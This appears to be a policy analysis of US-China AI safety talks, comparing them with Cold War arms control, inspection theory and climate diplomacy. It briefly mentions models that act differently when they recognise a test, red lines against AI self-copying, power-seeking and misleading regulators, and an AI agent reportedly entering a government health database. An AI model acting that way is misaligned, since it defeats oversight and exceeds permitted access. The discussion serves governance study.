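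Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two governments only to admit that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first. He suggests naming contacts, sorting incidents into classes and agreeing on emergency procedures. These arrangements would help most in the first hours of a crisis, when each side is trying to understand what the other intended, but they wouldn't guarantee that the other side answers. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and they had the same trouble after later incidents.

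Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes a smaller first step, "selective sharing", in which officials begin by discussing incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would not help in an emergency, but it would let officials practise and learn what the other side considers serious. The Hugging Face breach would be a good first case because investigators have already published a great deal about it.

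### The dispute over scope

Supporters of the talks disagree about their purpose. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange among technical experts, without concessions from either side. They would begin with AI that helps hackers, AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, China's policy of releasing its models openly, and Chinese access to American models. They do not want a treaty, or even shared norms, for now.

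In what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, each government adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is wise, and tells the other what it learned. The Lima statement worked this way. Such an exchange could survive a brief downturn in the wider relationship, since there would be no bargain for either government to break.

Others want the talks to achieve more. McGuire thinks they should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the two governments define red lines for AI in hacking, biology, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that the two sides might eventually agree on red lines, but only after rebuilding some trust.

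Another problem with McGuire's version is that China would have to accept the heavier limits. Cai Cuihong writes that China is open to mutual exchanges on testing and incidents but won't passively accept rules that the United States has defined alone. James Lewis, the sceptic at the Center for European Policy Analysis, has taken part in negotiations with China. Asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no." He thinks the two governments see the risks too differently and lack the necessary data. He would start with standards and guidelines.

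MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about the next year, but they don't mention that parallel action can only produce measures that each government would take whatever the other did. In a trust game, the most important steps are those a state will take only if it expects its rival to do the same, such as delaying a powerful model. Parallel action might still make those steps possible later, because officials who regularly compare test results would learn how worried the other side's experts are and how much work those experts have done, which is harder to fake than a speech.

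Some American officials fear that talks could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Kratsios worries about a gradual move towards global governance. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent, who runs the talks, said after Shenzhen that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

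Even a purely technical exchange carries this risk. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment among the subjects to share, and describe it as making sure that models do what their users intend. Alignment in this sense makes a model safer, but also a better product and a more reliable weapon. A detailed test for hacking ability is similarly useful to anyone who wants to train a model that is better at hacking.

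The risk varies a lot by subject. Sheehan suggests working on sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model during testing, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. A better sandbox helps whoever uses it without giving anyone a new weapon. The Asia Society thinks that biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest early topic, since neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities. It considers hacking especially sensitive because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and American fears of technology theft. Hacking is also the risk that most worries American officials and that brought Washington back to the talks, but they may be able to share less about it than about other risks.

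## Unofficial talks between experts and former officials

Unofficial talks, known as Track 2, exist largely because a professor can ask another country questions without revealing anything about their own government's policy. An American official who asked what limits on AI hacking tools China would accept, for example, would reveal that Washington may be considering some. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one Track 2 dialogue with China, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks give governments "total deniability". He also says that officials don't have time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies of every issue, and hope that outsiders will do this work for them.

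Before an idea from unofficial talks can become a negotiating position, an expert has to find it worth repeating and know somebody who advises a leader. The leader needs a reason to want it at that moment, and negotiators then have to find wording that the other side will accept. Experts have little control over what happens after the advice.

Some experts influence policy more directly by becoming officials. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023) lists McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Henry Kissinger among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control held around 1960. The three served consecutively as national security adviser from 1961 to 1975.

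### The case against missile defences

The best-known attempt to pass an idea between rival governments this way began at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists met in July 1957. In the 1960s, American scientists used these meetings to argue against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 300. Its rival can restore the balance by adding 300 warheads, probably for less than the defence cost. The defence also gives its owner a reason to strike first. If the rival launched all 1,000 warheads, 700 would get through, but if the owner first destroyed 800 of them in a surprise attack, the defence could stop the other 200. If both countries have such defences, each has a reason to attack before the other does.

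In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) credits a community of American experts with the ideas behind nuclear arms control. No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about what one would be like. In Adler's account, Washington adopted the experts' ideas, which then spread to Moscow.

Soviet scientists weren't easily convinced by the case against ABMs. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* describes how Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation to Pugwash, was deeply sceptical when he heard it in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, also thinks scientists needed smaller groups as well as the conferences to have any political effect. The main one was a US-Soviet study group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty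 led on the American side from 1962 to 1975. According to von Hippel's *Arms control physics*, Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, went on to help change their government's position.

### Kosygin says no

The British government made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London in February 1967. According to an American diplomat's notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he fully understood how one side's defences could lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He still rejected the conclusion, saying that if governments gave up ABMs, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also thought the British were simply supporting the Americans.

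US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried again that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him explaining the danger of missile defences to "a bemused Kosygin" over lunch. Benjamin Read noted in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* that Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones.

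Kosygin also had practical objections. He refused to discuss defensive systems alone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Glassboro. President Lyndon Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well, but Kosygin saw little chance of progress on disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty with the United States, which limited each country to two defended sites, too few to protect its whole territory. The two governments signed limits on offensive missiles the same day, which met Kosygin's objection to a deal on defences alone.

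### What changed Moscow's mind?

Evangelista thinks Soviet scientists were crucial. Kosygin could dismiss the argument against ABMs as American self-interest when McNamara or the British made it, but less easily when it came from Soviet academicians whom the leadership respected. At a Pugwash meeting in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a Soviet military official argued against it, and political leaders learned of their disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December. When arms talks opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators themselves made the case against ABMs.

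The weak point in this account is that there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told the leaders, though Evangelista shows that they had access. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, says that one obstacle to research on the conferences is that they were private. Soviet negotiators may also have used American arguments only to show that they were ready for a deal.

Sceptics attribute the deal to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to cost, technology and parity rather than to unofficial talks. Kosygin told the British that he didn't want ABMs because they were very costly, and at Glassboro he complained about how many requests he got for money for peaceful construction. The Soviet system around Moscow was disappointing, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system that Soviet leaders had reason to think would be better. By about 1970, the Soviet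 Union had caught up with the United States in intercontinental missiles, so a deal would no longer leave it behind.

Cost alone can't explain why the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, because it could have stopped building its own defences without one. It needed a treaty to stop American defences, which were worth stopping only if they threatened the Soviet ability to retaliate. Soviet generals could have reached that conclusion without the Pugwash scientists. The scientists also made the stranger argument that Soviet defences would make the Soviet Union less safe. Kosygin found this absurd in 1967, and there is little evidence that Soviet leaders ever came to believe it.

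The two governments didn't have to believe the scientists' argument to sign the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to reach by giving both governments a respectable reason for something they wanted anyway. But the treaty didn't end the arms race. As Kosygin had predicted, both countries kept spending on offensive weapons, and they added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

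The argument against missile defence lasted longest among the scientists. After Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defence programme in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the group recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile, and asked whether the Americans had since changed their minds.

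### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The closest AI counterpart to Doty's group is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019, after Brookings approached the centre's head, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026.

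In January 2025, participants in the talks described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, was leading the American team at the time. The Chinese team drew on a pool of nearly 30 experts, including specialists in cybersecurity and international security. The two teams published nothing about the talks for the first few years.

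Early on, the teams exchanged memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these were among its most useful products. A military that believes its rival doesn't understand AI's weaknesses will expect that rival to deploy unsafe systems, and may cut corners itself to keep up. Even if the belief is mistaken, it can keep two frightened states racing. The memos gave each team evidence that experts on the other side knew about the problems, though not that the other side's military did.

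The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, avoided saying which country had caused an accident, so that neither team had to defend its own government. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The two teams took turns choosing the scenarios, which showed what each considered most dangerous.

For their glossary, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published and didn't try to agree on a shared one, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The first six terms, which they discussed in Munich in February 2024, included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Comparing definitions can't settle a dispute, but it can stop negotiators from signing a sentence that means different things in Beijing and Washington. A similar entry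 for "involved" would have helped with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together mostly computer scientists and AI governance experts. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

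In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement proposing five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

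Later meetings focused on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that governments could verify. The participants broadly agree and make their appeals publicly, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua teams mostly try in private to understand their disagreements.

### Did official texts borrow from them?

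Some proposals from both dialogues later appeared in official texts, but each has another possible origin:

| Unofficial proposal | Later official text | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons (Brookings–Tsinghua) | Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, November 2024 | American nuclear policy had promised to keep a human "in the loop" since 2022 |
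| AI must not copy itself without explicit human approval (International Dialogues, March 2024) | A statement by 27 countries and the EU in Seoul in May 2024, which named this among severe risks | AI testers had been studying self-copying since 2023, and China didn't sign |
| Classify AI incidents and agree on how to communicate about them (members of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks) | The US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Others had proposed similar channels |

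The nuclear principle is the dialogue's best-known success. Kahl said the participants were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, also linked the presidents' agreement to the dialogue's work. But MacCarthy and Schonander think both governments already favoured this restraint. The dialogue may still have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts could accept such wording, which would have made it less risky to propose.

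The Seoul text is closer in wording to the scientists' red line, and both use the phrase "without explicit human approval". China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued six months after the Beijing meeting, also warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power. Its drafters could have drawn on the scientists' statement, or equally on the same research.

### What can rivals safely discuss?

Experts from rival countries can also reveal too much. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, values talks with China partly because they reveal its successes and failures in AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Such remarks could reasonably make Chinese participants wary of what they disclose.

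Two studies from 2025 tried to find suitable topics. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint research in an area would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared safety protocols may be suitable. For example, a protocol can specify when a developer should test a model and who should see the results without revealing how the model works. Verification is less obviously safe, because an engineer who helps design a monitoring device may also learn how to fool it.

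For *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground by comparing more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found overlapping concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they work, along with support for involving many groups in governance. This method identifies topics that both countries are willing to write about, but it doesn't show that those topics are safe to discuss, since more reliable AI also makes weapons better.

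Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have drawn up a more specific list for military AI. In a set of papers introduced by Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl suggests that the two countries:

- exchange their principles for testing military AI and the way they document tests, "not code"
- notify each other of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms
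- agree on ways to check that a crisis message is real, and promise not to fake one with AI
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

Kahl's list relies on judgement rather than a systematic comparison of risks, but he clearly explains why cooperation is hard. Military AI is difficult to tell from civilian AI, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone uses AI. Showing a rival enough to prove it either way could expose weaknesses or help the rival's spies.

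### Who is in the room

People who join a dialogue on AI safety usually think that AI is dangerous and that talking helps, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments would accept. This is particularly true of the International Dialogues, since scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend. Outsiders learned more about the debate in Moscow from the Pugwash meeting where a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed than they would have from a unanimous statement.

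Many Chinese participants work for state universities or think tanks and can't openly contradict their government, so Americans can't be sure whether they are hearing a personal opinion or an official line. But these ties to the state may also help participants bring ideas from the talks to Chinese leaders. Soviet scientists had to please their government too, and Millionshchikov mattered because Soviet leaders listened to people like him. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have similar access but doesn't answer. Xi publicly praised Yao in a letter in 2024, which shows respect for him but not that Xi takes his advice on AI safety.

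Access also depends on who runs the official talks. The Tsinghua centre has close ties to Chinese diplomats, and Kahl served under Biden. But the US Treasury and China's trade officials have run the official dialogue since September 2026, so participants in the unofficial talks may not know the officials now in charge.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams know a lot about security policy, but few members build frontier models. In January 2025, the Chinese participant Lu Chuanying said current methods wouldn't lead to human-level AI, a view he based partly on his own experience with tools that generate text and images. Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant, said experts in China disagreed fiercely about this. Such discussions show what policy experts expect, but they are a poor way to find out what the most advanced models can do. Schneider said nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's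 military.

The International Dialogues have more technical expertise, but Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She wants them to be able to attend meetings without worrying that it will make future travel or academic exchanges harder. She thinks the main obstacles to progress in official talks are political. If she is right, adding more scientists to unofficial meetings won't be enough to overcome them.

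### Who claims the credit

Most accounts of what unofficial talks achieve come from people who took part in them or funded them. For example, in a September 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He knew more about the meetings than almost anyone, but he also had an interest in persuading his superiors that they were worthwhile. Some of the research on safe topics has the same problem, since Bengio, one of Bucknall's co-authors, regularly takes part in the International Dialogues.

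Unusual proposals would be a better test of the dialogue's influence than principles that both governments already hold. A good candidate is Kahl's suggested promise not to use AI against nuclear command systems, which neither government is known to have made. If that promise appeared in an official text, and records showed that participants had explained it to officials beforehand, the evidence of the dialogue's influence would be much stronger than it is for the Lima statement.

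## How talks turn into commitments

To turn a shared fear into a commitment, two governments need terms that each prefers to no deal, a way to check that the other side complies, and the consent of people at home who could block or undo the deal. If any of these is missing, they can talk for years and never commit to anything. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests met these conditions only after negotiators dropped the part that would have done most to slow the arms race.

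### The 1963 test ban

Public alarm about nuclear testing grew with the size of the bombs. ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, traces the talks partly to concern about fallout from ever larger explosions. An American test reached 15 megatons, and a Soviet one reached 50. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. Researchers soon found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth.

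The Soviet Union agreed in principle to inspections in June 1957 but wouldn't say how many, according to Time's chronology of the talks. The next summer, scientists from eight countries, half from each Cold War bloc, met in Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land and 10 on ships, which they thought could identify most underground explosions above five kilotons. When the instruments couldn't tell a bomb from an earthquake, they thought inspectors could visit the site. Formal negotiations opened in October, and the three nuclear powers soon stopped testing while they talked.

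The experts' agreement didn't last. American underground tests that October produced data suggesting that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American scientists then calculated that a large enough cavern would muffle an explosion. Better science made agreement harder in this case, because it implied that a full ban would need closer inspection. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of looking for excuses to send more inspectors.

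By early 1963, in talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The disagreement was mainly political rather than seismological. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven, and Khrushchev thought inspectors would spy. His worry was reasonable, since Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane in 1960.

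Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect because they spread debris that other countries could collect using aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that in September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused. In July 1963 it accepted similar terms that also covered tests in space and under water, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that by leaving out underground tests, they avoided the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

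That explains the kind of treaty they signed but not when they signed it, because atmospheric tests had been just as easy to detect in 1961. Over the next two years, both superpowers completed large series of tests and lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow fell out with China, which was working on its own bomb. By 1963, the Soviet government preferred a limited ban to no ban.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. To win over the military chiefs, he promised extensive underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better detection. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

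The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, though France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a public health success but adds that it helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb cited by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

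Voters had mostly feared fallout from nuclear tests, and once the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had reduced it, much of the pressure for a full ban disappeared. Governments didn't agree on a full ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force. An AI agreement might similarly stop the incidents that voters notice, such as AI-run attacks on hospitals, without slowing the race to superintelligence, and make the public less likely to object to that race.

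### Why inspections can block a deal

The dispute over underground tests was typical, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. For example, a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles also shows the rival how to attack the base. Most theories hold that states arm because they fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect.

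A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that secretly tries to build a weapon succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded, inspectors catch it with probability *τ*. The attempt costs *k*, and the weapon is worth *G* more to the state than the punishment for cheating would leave it with. The deal creates a surplus *S*, which can reward the state for complying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies if:

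[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *λ* is 20% and *k* is 1. Inspectors need a 12.5% chance of catching an attempt if the weapon is worth 20, and a 62.5% chance if it is worth 40. If inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching an attempt would expose too many of the state's other secrets, a deal is possible for the weapon worth 20 but not for the one worth 40.

If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the weapon, because the state could let them look everywhere.

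Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam from assassination at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

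Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, a shortage its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after satellites had made the launchers easy to count. In the early 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, such as those at one Soviet factory, where inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted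 missiles.

Coe and Vaynman judge the risk of inspections by what leaders thought of it, which weakens their evidence because leaders who want a deal have a reason to play down the risk. Soviet officials decided in the mid-1980s that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it. The sensor helped, but Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement, had also come to power. The interwar case is harder to explain this way, since Britain wanted disarmament and still rejected inspectors.

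### Inspecting AI developers

An inspector who examines a missile leaves the missile behind. One who copies an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves with the model. The conflict between openness and security is therefore probably worse for AI than for most weapons, but it depends on what inspectors look at:

| What inspectors examine | What they learn about compliance | What else they could learn |
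|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | Very little |
| Chips in a data centre | How much computing power it has | Its layout and weak points |
| Chip records of training runs | Whether a run exceeded an agreed limit | What the developer is working on |
| A finished model's answers to test questions | Some of what it can do | Abilities that could help an attacker |
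| Weights and training code | Nearly everything about that model | How to copy it |

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the first agreed limits on AI should cover things rivals can observe from outside, such as very large data centres. Developers could get around these limits by moving work to smaller sites or improving their algorithms, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground after the test ban.

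*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread widely through the economy. AI meets both conditions. The same data centre can serve a bank, a hospital and an army, so inspectors looking for the army's work would also see the other users' work.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that make the problem less severe. First, an outside body could inspect and report only whether a state complied, though each side would have to trust it not to leak or take sides. Second, better sensors could reduce the need for visits. For AI, the counterpart to the missile sensor would be a chip that reports only whether a training run exceeded a limit, which is close to the hardware that Aarne and Petrie study. Third, open societies are easier to watch without inspectors, which the United States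 saw as a disadvantage in its dealings with the Soviet Union. For AI, the advantage is partly reversed, because leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so Washington can test them without asking, while the best American models are closed. Neither government can see what the other's developers keep unreleased. Companies already let American and British testers examine some models before release, but they trust those governments, so this is weak evidence that they would admit testers from a rival.

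### From Kyoto to Paris

The first climate treaty, the framework convention of 1992, committed its parties to avoid dangerous interference with the climate and to report their emissions, but it set no limits on those emissions. The US Senate approved it within months.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits only for industrialised countries, which had to cut emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. Five months before negotiators agreed on it, US senators had voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that spared developing countries from limits over the same period. Bill Clinton's administration signed Kyoto anyway but never sent it to the Senate. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Countries that stayed in generally complied, helped by the collapse of Soviet-bloc industry after 1990. Emissions grew fastest in countries without limits.

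Governments tried to replace the Kyoto Protocol with a broader treaty in Copenhagen in 2009, but failed. They then moved towards letting each country choose its own target, and in Warsaw in 2013 they invited all countries to prepare one.

On 12 November 2014, after months of private talks, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither target depended on the other. But China had long insisted that rich countries act first, and American opponents of climate treaties had pointed to China's lack of limits, so each country's target weakened an argument against the other's.

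In the announcement, the two presidents said that countries' responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase that softened the old division between rich and poor countries. Negotiators in Lima used the phrase a month later, and it reappeared in the Paris Agreement of 2015. This repeated wording is much better evidence of influence than timing alone. The two presidents made an existing plan much more likely to succeed, but governments had already chosen the system of national targets, and the European Union had announced its own target in October.

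Under the Paris Agreement, countries have to submit a target every five years and report on progress, but they don't have to meet the target. This design let the US join without the Senate's approval. In the last hours of the talks, American officials noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. That wording could have created a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval, so it was changed to "should".

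Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and it took effect in 11 months, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol. To get this participation, the agreement left countries free to promise too little. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C even if governments kept every pledge. The United States joined without Senate approval, which also made it easy to leave. Trump has taken the country out of the agreement twice, and in January 2026 he ordered it to leave the 1992 UN climate convention too.

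Voluntary pledges suit climate change better than they would suit a race to superintelligence, where other countries' caution can't make up for a single defector. In AI, pledges make more sense for work where each country's contribution adds to the others', such as testing models, reporting incidents and fixing software.

### Who has to consent at home

A formal treaty on AI would need 67 votes in the US Senate. The president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could cancel it. Congress could also pass a law, by ordinary majorities, that takes effect when other countries adopt similar rules. Such a law would be harder to undo than an executive agreement.

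Chinese leaders don't face a comparable vote, but they need ministries and an army that will carry out what they sign. Companies matter in both countries because they own most of the models that an agreement would cover.

Political upheaval can hinder arms control, but Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty created by leadership changes and unrest can also make it possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to hedge by writing lightly monitored agreements, while rivals that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive inspections. On AI, the United States and China seem closer to the second case, since they have few understandings to protect and are very suspicious of each other.

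### The AI summits

The declarations from the first four AI summits gained supporters as they included less about danger. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A smaller group, without China, also backed government testing of models before release.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. These were the most specific promises made at any AI summit, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could punish a company for ignoring them.

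The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, which Britain said didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance or deal sufficiently with national security. A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration about sharing AI's benefits. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, said at that summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but it could still endorse the declaration because the declaration required nothing of it.

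The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state but produces a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated agreement.

### The coalitions of autumn 2026

The autumn's initiatives had fewer supporters but stronger proposals. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signers included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not Britain, France, Japan or India. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that the absence of the United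 States and China leaves the prospects for global rules in doubt.

Countries without frontier developers had a practical reason to act. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The incident channel that the United States and China were about to announce wouldn't have covered Australia.

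The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, probably because it is an earlier version. The Canadian text calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list.

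The signers agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared format and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Most of the companies' duties come with conditions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and all signers will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. A firmer duty requires developers to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This duty covers unreleased models, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

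Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the Call has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. Still, three leading American companies accepted duties in a document that their own government didn't sign. If the companies fulfil those duties, the Call will have had some effect in the United States without the US government's consent.

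### Guterres's deadline and Burnham's compact

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's own call to action mostly concerned investment in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

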